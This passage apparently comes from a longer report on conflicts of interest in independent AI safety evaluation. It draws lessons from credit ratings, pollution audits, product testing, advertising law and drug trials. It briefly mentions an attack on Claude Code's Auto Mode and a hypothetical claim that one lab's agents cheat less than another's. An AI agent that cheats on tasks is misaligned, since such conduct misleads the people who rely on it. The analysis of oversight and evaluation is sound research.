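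Bak-Coleman gives three examples. During METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic, one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and METR recorded "No" under simultaneous employment. A researcher who had left OpenAI by September 2025 worked on METR's May 2026 risk report, which covered OpenAI, and the report's checklist didn't show the researcher's earlier job there. A third person consulted for OpenAI on persuasion, contributed to the GPT-4o system card, and later co-wrote a Transluce report on how models including GPT-4o behave in conversations about mental health.

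Pending job talks seem the most serious of the three examples, because the evaluator stands to gain from the company's goodwill while the talks continue. The consulting was over and concerned a different subject. Bak-Coleman learned of the job talks from METR's own disclosures, so METR did not hide them, and its "No" was a correct answer to a badly framed question. None of the examples includes evidence that a finding changed.

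The essay is right about what the text says on competitors. Requirement 2.2 forbids control by the provider under test and doesn't mention its rivals. OpenAI could control an evaluator of Anthropic's models without breaking that rule, although the evaluator would have to disclose any shares OpenAI held in it. The question is practical because OpenAI appointed Goodfire after Anthropic had invested in it, but nothing public suggests that Anthropic controls Goodfire. The AI Evaluator Forum's later open letter partly closes the gap, because its condition on ownership and governance covers every frontier AI company, not only the one under test.

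AEF-1 seems to cover family only within the household. It addresses shares held by a spouse, an equivalent partner or a dependent, so it would miss the hypothetical sister, as well as close friends and former colleagues. A rule could workably cover siblings, parents and housemates, though not every friendship. METR has already shown that an evaluator can describe its staff's social ties in general terms.

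AEF-1 can do little about the pressure to protect future access, because an evaluator can't disclose a loss of access that hasn't happened. The best evidence that this pressure matters is METR's account of its pilot study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR wrote that its work depends on good relationships with companies and that this affected its choices. It let any company leave the study silently, objected to redactions only when they were fairly important, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the main findings.

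METR stands by its conclusions, and leaving out a claim that one can't defend is ordinary good practice. Its account is unusually frank, yet it shows why disclosure has limits. Readers now know that METR was somewhat gentle with the companies, but they can't adjust for this because they don't know which claims are missing or whom those claims concerned.

The last objection is that AEF-1 lets an evaluator's donors keep their stakes in AI companies secret. The percentages Transluce voluntarily discloses partly address this, apart from the gap for former employees and investors. Money may also be the wrong thing to look for. Bak-Coleman traces much of the field's funding to effective altruism, a movement whose charities have heavily funded work on catastrophic risks from AI. A donor from that movement might hope for alarming results even if they hurt the donor's own shares. *Key Institutional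 Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), a paper on how to set up AI assessors, reaches a similar view, treating disclosure and recusal as workable for financial conflicts but considering political and ideological ones harder to identify and contain.

The Forum does not appear to have published a reply to the second essay as of December 5, two days after it came out. A few extra lines on the checklist would fix most of the gaps the essay identifies, except those concerning future access and donors' beliefs.

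### What scientific journals ask for

Journals have asked authors about conflicts for decades, and their rules are shorter than AEF-1 and mostly broader. PNAS, a general science journal, treats an interest as relevant if it existed within the 48 months before submission. Under that rule, the researcher who moved from OpenAI to METR would have to disclose the OpenAI job in any paper submitted before late 2029.

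Many medical journals use the disclosure form of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, which covers most relationships from the past 36 months and support for the work itself with no time limit. It includes payments to an author's institution as well as to the author. The committee also recognizes that personal relationships, rivalries and beliefs can be conflicts. It tells authors to avoid agreements that let a sponsor interfere with their access to the data or their freedom to publish. That rule would be hard to follow for an evaluator if the lab it evaluates can redact its evidence.

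Medical guideline panels go beyond disclosure. As Bak-Coleman points out, the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology treat a tie to a company as a conflict of interest if the company's product competes with one the guideline covers. A panelist with such a tie can join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations. An AI evaluator could copy this quite easily by letting someone who recently worked at OpenAI explain how a model works but not decide how to describe the risk.

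Journals can also check an author's answers against other records. In the United States, drug and device companies must report what they pay doctors to a public database called Open Payments. In 2018, reporters from ProPublica and The New York Times compared payment records with the papers of José Baselga, the chief medical officer of Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center. They found that he had left industry payments out of dozens of articles, and he resigned. AI has no such database, so a false "No" on an evaluator's checklist would probably be discovered only through a leak.

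### The law on published rankings

AEF-1 is voluntary, but publishers must follow advertising law, and a safety ranking can count as advertising if it promotes something its publisher sells. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices. Its Endorsement Guides explain how it applies that power when somebody other than the seller recommends a product. The endorser must clearly disclose any connection to the seller that the audience wouldn't expect and that could affect how much weight people give the endorsement.

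The FTC revised the guides in 2023, and a material connection can now be a free product or early access to one, as well as money. If a start-up gets a model two weeks before its competitors and its favorable test then appears in the lab's launch announcement, the early access probably needs a disclosure. The guides also give the example of a headphone review site that accepts payment for higher places in its rankings, which they treat as deceptive even if the site never claims to be objective.

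A separate FTC rule, in effect since October 2024, prohibits a business from misrepresenting a site or organization it controls as a source of independent reviews of a product category that includes its own products. Penalties exceed $50,000 per violation. The rule still allows a company to rank itself under its own name.

EU law puts more weight on whether readers can check the comparison. Directive 2006/114/EC defines comparative advertising as advertising that identifies a competitor or its products. It must compare products that meet the same need and compare relevant, verifiable features objectively. It must not mislead people or denigrate competitors. In a 2006 case between the supermarkets Lidl and Colruyt, the EU's Court of Justice held that an advertiser who leaves out the details of a comparison must tell people where and how they can easily examine them.

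The word "competitor" limits who these rules cover. In 2025 the same court held, in a case about the German insurance comparison site Check24, that a comparison service isn't engaged in comparative advertising if it doesn't supply the products itself. An independent ranking business would therefore fall outside these rules, although EU law on misleading practices would still apply to it. The table shows how the rules would probably work for AI.

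| Case | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| A software company ranks the labs that supply it | Disclose discounts, credits or early access if the ranking works as an endorsement | Usually not comparative advertising, but it must not mislead |
| A cloud company ranks models that it sells | Must not present the ranking as coming from an independent body | The stricter rules apply if it also competes with the model makers |
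| A lab publishes a test that compares its model with rivals' | Needs a reasonable basis for the claims | If it is advertising, the comparison must be objective and open to checking |
| A security company includes its own modified model in a ranking | Must not imply that the ranking is independent | The stricter rules apply to the comparison with rival products |

These laws have large gaps. A research paper with no sales pitch generally doesn't count as an advertisement, and both systems let a company choose an easy test and describe it accurately. But the EU requires comparisons to be verifiable, which could make private tests hard to use in advertisements. If OpenAI advertised in Europe that its agents cheat less than Anthropic's and relied on a security company's secret scenarios, it would have to explain how a customer could check the claim.

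### Experiments on disclosure

The best-known evidence that disclosure can backfire comes from *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), which asked students to estimate the value of coins in jars. Estimators saw each jar briefly from a distance and earned more for accurate guesses. Advisers could inspect the jars closely, and each gave an estimator a suggested value.

The researchers varied how they paid the advisers and what the estimators knew. When advisers earned more if the estimators guessed accurately, they suggested $16.48 on average. When advisers earned more if the estimators guessed high, they suggested $20.16 if the estimators didn't know about this incentive and $24.16 if they did, so disclosure roughly doubled the exaggeration. Estimators who knew about the conflict trusted the advice less, but they didn't lower their guesses enough to offset the higher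 suggestions, and they earned less than estimators who hadn't been told.

Cain and colleagues suggest two reasons why advisers may exaggerate more after disclosing a conflict of interest. Advisers may expect listeners to discount what they hear, or they may feel that having warned listeners gives them license to exaggerate. Either reason could apply to a company that states at the top of its report that it sells guardrails and then chooses the harshest defensible test.

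The experiment is a poor model of AI evaluation in other respects. The students had no professional standards or reputations to protect, nobody could publicly prove them wrong, and they couldn't refuse the payment. Later studies changed some of these conditions and got different results. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to accept a conflict, and those who would have to disclose it were more likely to turn it down. In *Conflicts of Interest Disclosure as a Reminder of Professional Norms* (2019), Sah found that disclosure could make advice less biased when advisers were thinking about a duty to put clients first.

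These results suggest that disclosure works better on evaluators than on their readers. A lab's fee is less attractive to an evaluator that must disclose it on the first page of every report, even if nobody reads that page carefully.

Experiments give little reason to count on expert readers to use disclosures well. *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (Kesselheim and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment in which 269 doctors read summaries of invented drug trials. The doctors were about half as willing to prescribe a drug when told that industry, rather than the government, had paid for its trial. They marked down rigorous industry trials as well as weak ones. *Effect of Revealing Authors' Conflicts of Interests in Peer Review* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2019) reports a trial at a medical journal with 1,480 manuscripts. Reviewers who saw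 the authors' disclosures rated the papers about the same as reviewers who didn't.

Readers may discount a conflicted evaluator's results too little, too much or not at all. If a conflict inflates a score by b points and a reader takes off d points, the remaining error is b − d, so the reader ends up closer to the truth only if d is between 0 and 2b. For example, a guardrail seller might report a 20% attack success rate where a fair test would find 16%. A reader who takes off three points gets 17%, which is closer to the truth, but one who halves the figure gets 10%, which is further from it than the reported 20%. If the seller's test had been fair, any discount would have made the reader less accurate.

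None of these studies involved AI evaluations. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* calls for research on how conflicts affect AI evaluators' judgment. Such research would be fairly cheap. Researchers could give evaluators identical test records, tell half the evaluators that the provider is a client, and compare the two groups' reports.

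### What a useful disclosure contains

Readers learn almost nothing from a statement that an evaluator "may have relationships with some of the companies mentioned." A useful disclosure lists the evaluator's ties to the tested company and its rivals, including credits, early access and job talks as well as fees. It gives the dates of each tie and its size as a share of the evaluator's revenue, and identifies which of the ranked companies would like the result.

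The disclosure should also describe the choices that a conflict of interest could have influenced. A security company might write that guardrails bring in 60% of its revenue and that two of the five labs it ranks are testing clients. It could add that it published all three tests it ran, attacked every model the same number of times with the same settings, and showed one client the results a week early, then made one of the four changes that client requested. If it instead disclosed that it had attacked its clients' models half as often as the others, readers would know which scores to distrust and in which direction.

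*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a paper on evaluators who work inside labs, says that disclosure statements make possible sources of bias "more visible and easier to manage". Someone still has to manage them, for example by taking a conflicted person off the work or having someone else rerun the test. Disclosure doesn't make the evaluator less dependent on the lab, and a reader who has only the disclosure can't recover a finding that the evaluator left out.

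Many readers will never see the disclosure because they encounter the safety score in a headline, a sales presentation or a lab's launch announcement, without the footnotes. Evaluators could help by putting their most important tie to each company on the same line as its score, so that a table of results shows which of the ranked companies are customers.

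## Credit ratings and audits: what happens when the rated party pays

An evaluator that discloses a payment still receives it. Companies have paid agencies to rate their bonds for more than fifty years, and economists have measured the effects far more closely than anyone has measured the effects of similar payments in AI evaluation.

A credit rating is a grade of how likely a borrower is to repay a debt, from AAA down to D for default. Bonds rated BBB− or better count as investment grade. Many pension funds and money market funds can buy only those, so a borrower with a better rating can pay less interest.

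### How borrowers came to pay

Rating agencies originally charged the investors who used their ratings. That business depended on subscribers not sharing the ratings. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) cites the observation that it ended just as cheap photocopying spread. In 1970, Moody's began charging issuers, the companies that sell the bonds, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974. Anyone can now read most ratings for free. In 2008, S&P charged corporate issuers up to 0.0425% of a bond's value, with a minimum of $67,500, so rating a $500 million bond could bring in $212,500.

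Moody's began charging bond issuers instead of investors four years before S&P did. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) uses this gap to compare how the two agencies graded the same bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, S&P's grades were lower. After S&P began charging issuers too, its grades rose and the difference disappeared. S&P gave higher grades only to bonds that it expected to bring larger fees or that had lower credit quality.

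The pattern that Jiang and colleagues found fits a conflict of interest better than a correction of overly harsh grades. If S&P had only been correcting a general harshness, it would probably also have raised its grades on bonds that earned it small fees. Still, the comparison can't show which grades were more accurate, and S&P may have been too harsh when investors paid.

### Shopping for a rating

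An issuer that pays for ratings can also choose among them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that bundled mortgages into securities could show a deal to several agencies, see the rating each one proposed, and typically pay only for the ratings they published. Suppose each agency has a 20% chance of overrating a weak deal by honest mistake. If the agencies' errors are independent, an issuer that approaches three of them has a 49% chance of getting at least one favorable rating. It can publish only that rating, and investors never see the others.

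Shopping for a favorable rating is harder with ordinary corporate bonds. Moody's and S&P rate almost every bond that a company sells publicly in the United States, whether or not the company pays, and they can do so from its published accounts. To rate a bundle of mortgages, however, they need data that the issuer can withhold.

### When reputation keeps a rater honest

Rating agencies often argue that inflating grades would do them more harm than good because their business depends on their reputation. In *The Credit Ratings Game* (2012), Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro work out when that argument holds. In their model, a good investment never defaults and a bad one defaults with probability p. The rater receives a private signal of which kind it is, which is correct with probability e. The rater then proposes a grade, and the issuer decides whether to buy and publish it.

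If a rater praises an investment after a bad signal and the investment defaults, investors ignore that rater from then on. The rater loses its future profits, worth R. The default happens only if the signal was right and the bad investment then fails, so the expected loss is e × p × R. The rater inflates the grade when its fee, F, is larger:

F > e × p × R

For example, suppose a rater charges a fee of $500,000, has a signal that is right 90% of the time, and expects future profits of $3 million. If bad investments default 20% of the time, inflating the grade costs the rater $540,000 on average, which is more than the fee, so it tells the truth. In a boom, when bad investments default only 10% of the time, the expected cost falls to $270,000 and the rater inflates the grade.

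The fee also depends on how many investors trust ratings rather than discounting them because they understand the rater's incentives. The more trusting investors there are, the more an issuer can earn from an inflated grade and the more it will pay for one.

Evidence from the housing boom fits the prediction. Bolton and colleagues cite a study by Griffin and Tang of collateralized debt obligations, which are securities that repackage other debts. Griffin and Tang found that agencies adjusted the results of their own credit models before assigning a grade. The adjustments nearly always favored the issuer and grew sharply between 2003 and 2007. Of the AAA-rated portions they examined, 98.6% did not meet the agencies' own stated standard for AAA.

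Adding a second rater can make matters worse even if both are honest. A single rater whose signal is right 90% of the time mistakenly approves 10% of bad investments. With two such raters, an issuer that publishes only the better grade gets 19% of bad investments approved. A competitor may also take some of the future profits that made honesty worthwhile, which lowers R.

Competition also reduces the fee a rater can charge for an inflated grade, which weakens the incentive to inflate. In the model, investors are better off with two honest raters than with one that inflates, but best off with one honest rater. Whether competition helps them therefore depends on whether it stops raters from inflating grades.

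Bolton and colleagues recommend requiring issuers to pay before they see a grade and publishing every grade they request. Upfront payment removes the rater's reward for giving a high grade, and publication prevents issuers from shopping around and disclosing only the best one. But a rater whose fee is guaranteed has less reason to do careful work, so they also recommend oversight of its methods. In 2008, New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, got the three main agencies to agree to upfront payment for mortgage-related products, but issuers could still keep a bad grade private.

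### What happened when Fitch grew

Becker and Milbourn tested how competition between rating agencies affected corporate bond ratings. Fitch, long a minor agency, issued fewer than a tenth of the ratings in the typical industry in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Its growth varied by industry. Between the late 1990s and the early 2000s, its share rose from 17% to 42% in real estate but only from 12% to 15% in one group of transport industries. This variation let them check whether Moody's and S&P changed their ratings more in the industries where Fitch's share grew more.

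Where Fitch's share was 14 percentage points higher, the older agencies rated companies higher, by an average equivalent to upgrading about one company in five by one step (such as from A− to A). Controlling for each company's finances reduced this to about one in nine and weakened the evidence for it. The effect on ratings of individual bonds was smaller still, at about one bond in 17.

The ratings also became less informative. In industries where Fitch had a small share, companies rated below investment grade were 7.7 times as likely as investment-grade companies to default within three years. Where Fitch had a large share, they were only 2.2 times as likely. Those figures come from one version of the analysis. The ratings also tracked bond prices less closely as Fitch's share rose.

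Becker and Milbourn found that companies' accounts predicted defaults no worse where Fitch was strong, so it's unlikely that Fitch had simply grown in industries where defaults were hard to predict. Ratings shopping is also an unlikely explanation, since issuers couldn't avoid a Moody's or S&P rating. That leaves the loss of future profits as the most plausible cause, though the study has no direct evidence of the agencies' reasoning.

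### Evidence that points the other way

Becker and Milbourn cite research finding that competition improved the ratings of insurance companies, which became more informative when S&P entered a market with a single established rater. They also cite a study by Covitz and Harrison, which found that concern for reputation outweighed the conflict of interest at Moody's and S&P between 1997 and 2002. Most of that period came before Fitch became a serious competitor, so this result is compatible with Becker and Milbourn's own findings.

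Charging investors doesn't guarantee impartial ratings either. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones, an agency that investors pay, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. An investor restricted to highly rated bonds may want a generous rating on a risky one, because it can then earn the extra interest without breaking the rules. A company that wants to use a cheap AI model could similarly prefer an evaluator who approves it.

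Ownership can also influence ratings. Berkshire Hathaway and Davis Selected Advisors together owned about 23.5% of Moody's from 2001 to 2010. Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2015), in *Does it matter who owns Moody's?*, found that Moody's rated bonds from companies in which these two shareholders had important investments more favorably than S&P did. Issuers paid both agencies, so the fees alone can't explain the difference. The comparison with S&P makes this stronger evidence than anything yet available on Meta's stake in Scale AI.

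The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) argues that the issuer-pays system gives a less biased signal than the alternatives. It points out that even among the mortgage-related securities at the center of the 2008 crisis, higher-rated ones defaulted less often over ten years. This shows that the agencies ranked the securities in roughly the right order, but not that the grades matched the actual risk of default. If AAA securities default 5% of the time and BBB securities 20%, the order is correct, but a pension fund that bought AAA securities believing they were nearly riskless has still been misled.

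### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to fix the problem comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, heavily polluting factories there have had to submit a yearly audit from a firm they choose and pay. The rules already limited a firm to three consecutive years at the same factory, and an auditor caught filing false reports could lose its license. But factories paid about $480 for an audit, although doing one properly at a textile plant cost about $800, so some auditors were evidently skipping measurements.

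*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year test of a different system, run with the state regulator. The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat to the new system. They chose an auditor at random for each of these factories, and a central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900. Engineering colleges rechecked a random 20% of the readings without notice, measuring the same pollutants in the same places, usually within a couple of weeks.

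In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned about $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700. Average pay stayed at $900.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of factories under the old rules, which showed how much the ordinary auditors had been hiding. The auditors reported that 7% of readings for particulates, a type of air pollution, were above the legal limit, while the back-checks found 59% above it. The table compares the two systems. "Just under the limit" means between 75% and 100% of it.

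| Measure | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as legal | 29% | About 5% |
| Particulate readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings just under the limit, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |
| Average understatement of pollution, in standard deviations | 0.30 | About 0.09 |

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more violations at the factories under the new rules, so better auditors don't explain the improvement. But the new rules didn't eliminate false reporting, since auditors still reported far more particulate readings just under the limit than the back-checks found.

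Factories under the new rules responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of factories under the old rules. The reductions came mostly from water pollution and from the dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. A few very high readings under the old rules also account for part of the average reduction. Capping the top 1% of readings cuts the estimate to 0.11, although Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think the high readings were genuine.

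The experiment tested all the changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. A factory that can choose its auditor will favor a lenient one even if a central pool pays. Without back-checks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and invent the numbers.

The evidence that paying for accuracy had its own effect is weaker. Reported pollution had been declining at the factories under the new rules, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy payments began. The payments began for all of these factories at once, so something else that changed at the same time could have caused the jump.

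### What Congress changed and what it only studied

The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after the collapses of Enron and WorldCom, limits the other services that an audit firm can sell to a company it audits. An auditor that earns $1 million from a client for the audit and $3 million for consulting risks losing $4 million if it delivers bad news. Giving up the consulting reduces the amount at risk to $1 million. A similar rule for AI would stop Accenture from evaluating Anthropic's models while selling services based on Claude.

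The act also created a nonprofit body that decides who can audit public companies, investigates auditors and sets fines, but companies still pay their own auditors. As Duflo and colleagues recount, Congress did not require companies to change auditors regularly, although three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) testified in favor of such a rule.

After the 2008 financial crisis, Senators Al Franken and Roger Wicker proposed that a board, instead of the issuer, choose which agency would rate new mortgage-related and similar securities. The Senate passed the proposal in May 2010 as part of the Dodd-Frank financial reform bill. A month later, House and Senate negotiators replaced it with a study. Inside Mortgage Finance's *Reg Reform Conferees Favor Credit Rating Agencies By Striking Franken Amendment* (2010) called this a major victory for the agencies.

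The final law, in the U.S. Code, requires the SEC to set up an assignment system after the study, but only as the SEC "determines is necessary or appropriate", which allowed it to take no further action. According to the law firm Orrick, the SEC's December 2012 report described an assignment system and two alternatives, and recommended a public discussion as the next step. The SEC held its *Credit Ratings Roundtable* (2013) the following May but never adopted the system.

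The SEC doesn't seem to have given a formal reason for not acting. Industry opposition, reported in GlobalCapital's *Industry Gears Up Opposition To Franken Amendment*, probably contributed, since a regulator with discretion can avoid a fight by not acting. The system also posed real difficulties. Congress had asked the SEC to examine how it would set fees, whether it would be constitutional, and whether it would create moral hazard, for example by making investors less careful because a public body had chosen the rater. A 2022 draft of the House Financial Services Committee's *Commercial Credit Rating Reform Act* again proposed an assignment board, which would also cover ordinary corporate issuers.

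### How far the lessons apply to AI

An AI company that pays for a safety evaluation can, like a bond issuer, choose an evaluator known for leniency, or commission several evaluations and publish only the most favorable. Many of its customers will take the result at face value, like the trusting investors in the credit-rating model. Evidence from bond ratings suggests that adding evaluators won't necessarily solve this, especially if AI companies can keep unfavorable results private.

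AI evaluators may also depend more on each client than rating agencies do, because a rating agency has thousands of clients while an evaluator of the most advanced AI models has only a handful of possible ones. Bolton and colleagues cite research finding that mortgage securities sold by large issuers during the 2004–2006 boom later lost more value than those sold by small issuers, which suggests that agencies had given their important customers more generous ratings.

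The comparison between credit ratings and AI safety evaluations is weakest on feedback about whether the judgments were right. Bond defaults are public, and agencies rate enough borrowers for patterns to appear. About 1% of the companies in Becker and Milbourn's data were in default three years after the rating, which gave them nearly 200 defaults to study. This feedback is still slow, because many bonds take ten or twenty years to mature.

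Severe AI harms are too rare to provide even that much evidence of an evaluator's accuracy. Suppose that 20 leading models come out in a year and each has a one in 1,000 chance of contributing to a catastrophe. The chance that none of them does is 98%. If the true risk were ten times higher, that chance would still be 82%. An evaluator that underestimated the danger tenfold would usually look as accurate as one that got it right.

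Reputation then does little to restrain evaluators. If the chance of catastrophe is one in 1,000, the formula from the ratings model implies that an evaluator with $100 million of future profits and a signal that is right 90% of the time risks only $90,000 by hiding a warning. A typical evaluation contract could easily be worth more. The model also assumes that investors can tell after a default whether the rater lied, which its authors call somewhat extreme. After an AI-assisted attack, outsiders might not even know which AI model the attacker used.

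When an AI evaluation misses a relatively common failure, the error can come to light much faster than an error in a bond rating. Anyone can attack a released model the day after an evaluator calls it secure. Johann Rehberger's attack on Claude Code's Auto Mode appeared in the same month as Anthropic's reassuring test result. An evaluator therefore has more reason to worry about its reputation if it exaggerates a released model's resistance to attack than if it understates a rare catastrophic risk.

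Back-checks could also work for AI, but they would need more preparation than in Gujarat. Auditors and back-checkers there used the same standard methods to measure pollution, so a large gap usually meant the auditor was wrong. AI test results can differ for other reasons, because evaluators choose their own attacks and settings and the provider may have updated the model between tests. A useful back-check would have to fix the model version, prompts and grading rules in advance.

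Random assignment also requires enough interchangeable auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year, and more of them wanted to join than the experiment needed. Far fewer organizations can examine an unreleased AI model, and they specialize in different risks, so random assignment could send a cybersecurity team to assess biological weapons risks.

Gujarat's factories also had a strong reason to respond to accurate reports, because the regulator could close them or cut off their water and electricity. About one in ten had lost these services in the year before the experiment. METR's reports on Anthropic are not backed by such enforcement powers.

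## Product tests, drug trials and security software

Consumer Reports is an American nonprofit that rates products from cars to house paint. Like METR, it has no power to stop a company from selling something. Manufacturers care about its ratings because shoppers rely on them, and the organization has spent decades making those ratings hard to influence.

### Who pays the tester

Consumer Reports has staff and anonymous "secret shoppers" buy its test products in ordinary stores at full price. It accepts no free samples, so manufacturers can't send it specially prepared units. It also takes no advertising, so they can't punish it by withdrawing ads. Since 1936, it has restricted the use of its name and ratings in advertising. If AI evaluators had a similar rule, a lab could not reward an evaluator for a good score by quoting it at a product launch.

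This independence is expensive. Consumer Reports' *Fighting for Safety, Health, and Fairness* puts the cost of the organization's product testing at $33 million a year. Independence also doesn't prevent mistakes. In January 2007, Consumer Reports withdrew a report in which most of the infant car seats had failed its tests. The federal road safety agency had found that the side-impact tests, meant to simulate a crash at 38 miles per hour, simulated one at closer to 70.

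UL Solutions, formerly Underwriters Laboratories, charges the manufacturers whose products it certifies. Fire insurers backed it when it began testing electrical equipment in Chicago in the 1890s, but manufacturers' fees later replaced the insurers' support. The US workplace safety regulator decides which laboratories' certificates count under its rules. It requires these laboratories to be independent of the companies that make or sell the equipment they test, but lets them charge those companies. Losing this recognition would cost UL far more than losing one client. UL's inspectors also visit factories unannounced to check that products still match the samples UL tested.

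Auto insurers and insurance associations, rather than carmakers or car buyers, wholly fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which crash-tests cars in the United States, according to IIHS's *Member groups*. Three insurance associations representing 80% of the US auto insurance market founded it in 1959, according to IIHS's *Who we are*. PropertyCasualty360 (2017) reported that IIHS buys the cars it tests.

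An insurer that relies on a crash rating loses money if the rating is wrong in either direction. Suppose it uses the rating to set aside $300 a year for injury claims on each of 100,000 cars. If the rating is too generous and the true cost is $400, the insurer loses $10 million a year. If the rating is too harsh and the true cost is $200, a better-informed competitor can charge less and take its customers.

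Insurers may prefer a car safety test that is somewhat too strict, because when a strict test pushes carmakers to add safety features, car buyers pay for the features and insurers pay fewer claims. But a company that insures every make of car has little reason to favor one make over another, which makes it a good sponsor for a ranking.

### Who would lose money over a wrong AI score

The closest AI equivalent is a buyer that uses a model internally, pays for the damage when the model fails, and can easily switch to another. A hospital that uses a model to summarize patient records would lose money if it trusted a privacy score that was too high, and would waste money on unnecessary protection if it trusted one that was too low.

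Such buyers seldom publish their tests, since each would bear the whole cost while its competitors shared the benefit. Insurers solved this by funding IIHS together. Twenty hospitals paying $250,000 a year each could give an evaluator an annual budget of $5 million, and if one withdrew, the evaluator would lose only 5% of it.

Insurers that cover losses from AI have a similar interest in accurate tests, but those that exclude these losses have little reason to pay for them. Many insurers are wary of the risk. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related liabilities from some policies.

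Even an insurer that covers AI has only a limited financial interest in preventing the worst outcomes. If its policy pays at most $50 million, a $10 billion disaster costs it no more than a $50 million one. It also loses nothing when outsiders are harmed, unless its customer is legally liable. Insurers could therefore be good sponsors for tests of data leaks or hijacked agents, but weaker ones for tests of catastrophic risk.

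An insurer can also have ties to the labs. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that launched publicly in July 2025, combines a safety standard for AI agents with audits and insurance. Its early investors included Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic. The company has a reason to audit accurately if it bears some of the insured losses, but it also earns more if more businesses decide AI agents are safe enough to deploy.

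### What the international standards allow

Many product testers work under standards from ISO and IEC, which also define the terms first, second and third party. ISO/IEC 17025 covers testing laboratories, 17065 covers organizations that certify products, and 17020 covers inspection bodies, which examine an item and judge whether it meets requirements. National accreditation bodies check that testers follow these standards.

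ISO/IEC 17020 is the most explicit about independence. Its 2012 edition divides inspection bodies into three types, which the International Accreditation Service explains in *Understanding ISO/IEC 17020:2012* (2021). The AI examples in the table are approximate because the standard was not written for AI evaluators.

| Type | Relation to the inspected items | Closest AI example |
|---|---|---|
| A | Independent of the parties; does not make, supply, own or use the items | An outside evaluator with no stake in any model |
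| B | A separate part of a company involved with the items; inspects only for that company | A provider's internal safety team |
| C | Part of a company involved with the items; may also inspect for others | Microsoft ranking models it sells, or Anthropic testing OpenAI's |

In March 2026, a new edition of ISO/IEC 17020 merged Types B and C into one category, "Type non-A", which ISO (2026) says reduces ambiguity. Inspection bodies have three years to switch, according to UKAS's *ISO/IEC 17020 Transition*, so the old labels will remain in use for a while.

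The new edition also makes clear that a Type A body can't make, sell, own or use "similar competitive items", as NATA's *ISO/IEC 17020:2026 Gap Analysis* (2026) notes. Rival labs fail this test. Scale AI would probably fail it too as a judge of AI models, because the rule covers common owners and their board appointees unless they can't influence an inspection. AEF-1 has no such ban.

Applied literally, the ban on using the item would disqualify almost every AI evaluator, since most use AI models to write code or grade answers. The 2012 edition exempts items that an inspection body needs for its own operations. AI evaluators would need the same exemption, with a limit on how much they could depend on any one model.

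A Type A inspection body can still charge the company it inspects an ordinary fee. NATA lists a rule against paying inspection staff in a way that influences results, and a duty to eliminate or minimize threats to impartiality, but neither rules out such a fee. A body can therefore qualify as independent under the same payment arrangement that caused trouble in credit ratings.

ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for laboratories, is more permissive. ACCREDIA (2022), Italy's accreditation body, generally accepts a laboratory that gets much of its revenue from a few customers, or belongs to its main client, if the laboratory has analyzed the risk. A manufacturer's own laboratory can also test for other companies, though ACCREDIA doesn't allow this for regulated construction products. So a reader could infer from an AI evaluator's accreditation that someone had checked its procedures, but not whether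 an AI lab owned it.

Certification has stricter rules. Under ISO/IEC 17065, a certifier can't design, make, install, distribute or maintain the products it certifies, or offer consultancy on them, according to Standards Malaysia's *Relationship between Certification Bodies and Consultancy* (2020). Under these rules, Microsoft could not certify models it distributes, and a company that helps providers harden their models could not certify those models. Malaysia's policy also bars people who have advised a company from helping to certify it for two years afterward, whereas the AEF-1 checklist covers only current jobs.

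A certifier must also have a group, representing a balance of interests, that advises it on threats to its impartiality. A2LA, an American accreditation body, gives the example of a certifier that charges extra for faster decisions, a practice the group might judge unsafe. If management ignores the advice, the group's members may alert regulators or the accreditation body. Gray Swan could set up a similar group to review how it treats its lab clients.

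### Drug trials that favor their sponsors

Medicine provides the best evidence of what happens when a company pays for a comparison between its product and a competitor's. *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (Heres, Davis and colleagues, 2006) collected 42 reports of trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs with one another. Drug companies had funded 33 of them. Two doctors read the abstracts of 30 of the company-funded reports, with the drugs' names and doses hidden, and judged which drug came out ahead. They picked the sponsor's drug in 27 (90%), including 19 of the 21 abstracts that had passed peer review.

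Eli Lilly funded five trials of its drug Zyprexa (olanzapine) against Janssen's Risperdal (risperidone), and all five favored Zyprexa. Three of the four trials that Janssen funded favored Risperdal, according to California Healthline's *Company-Funded Drug Trials Favor Company's Treatments*. A company might sponsor trials mainly when it has the better drug, but that can't explain why these results contradict one another.

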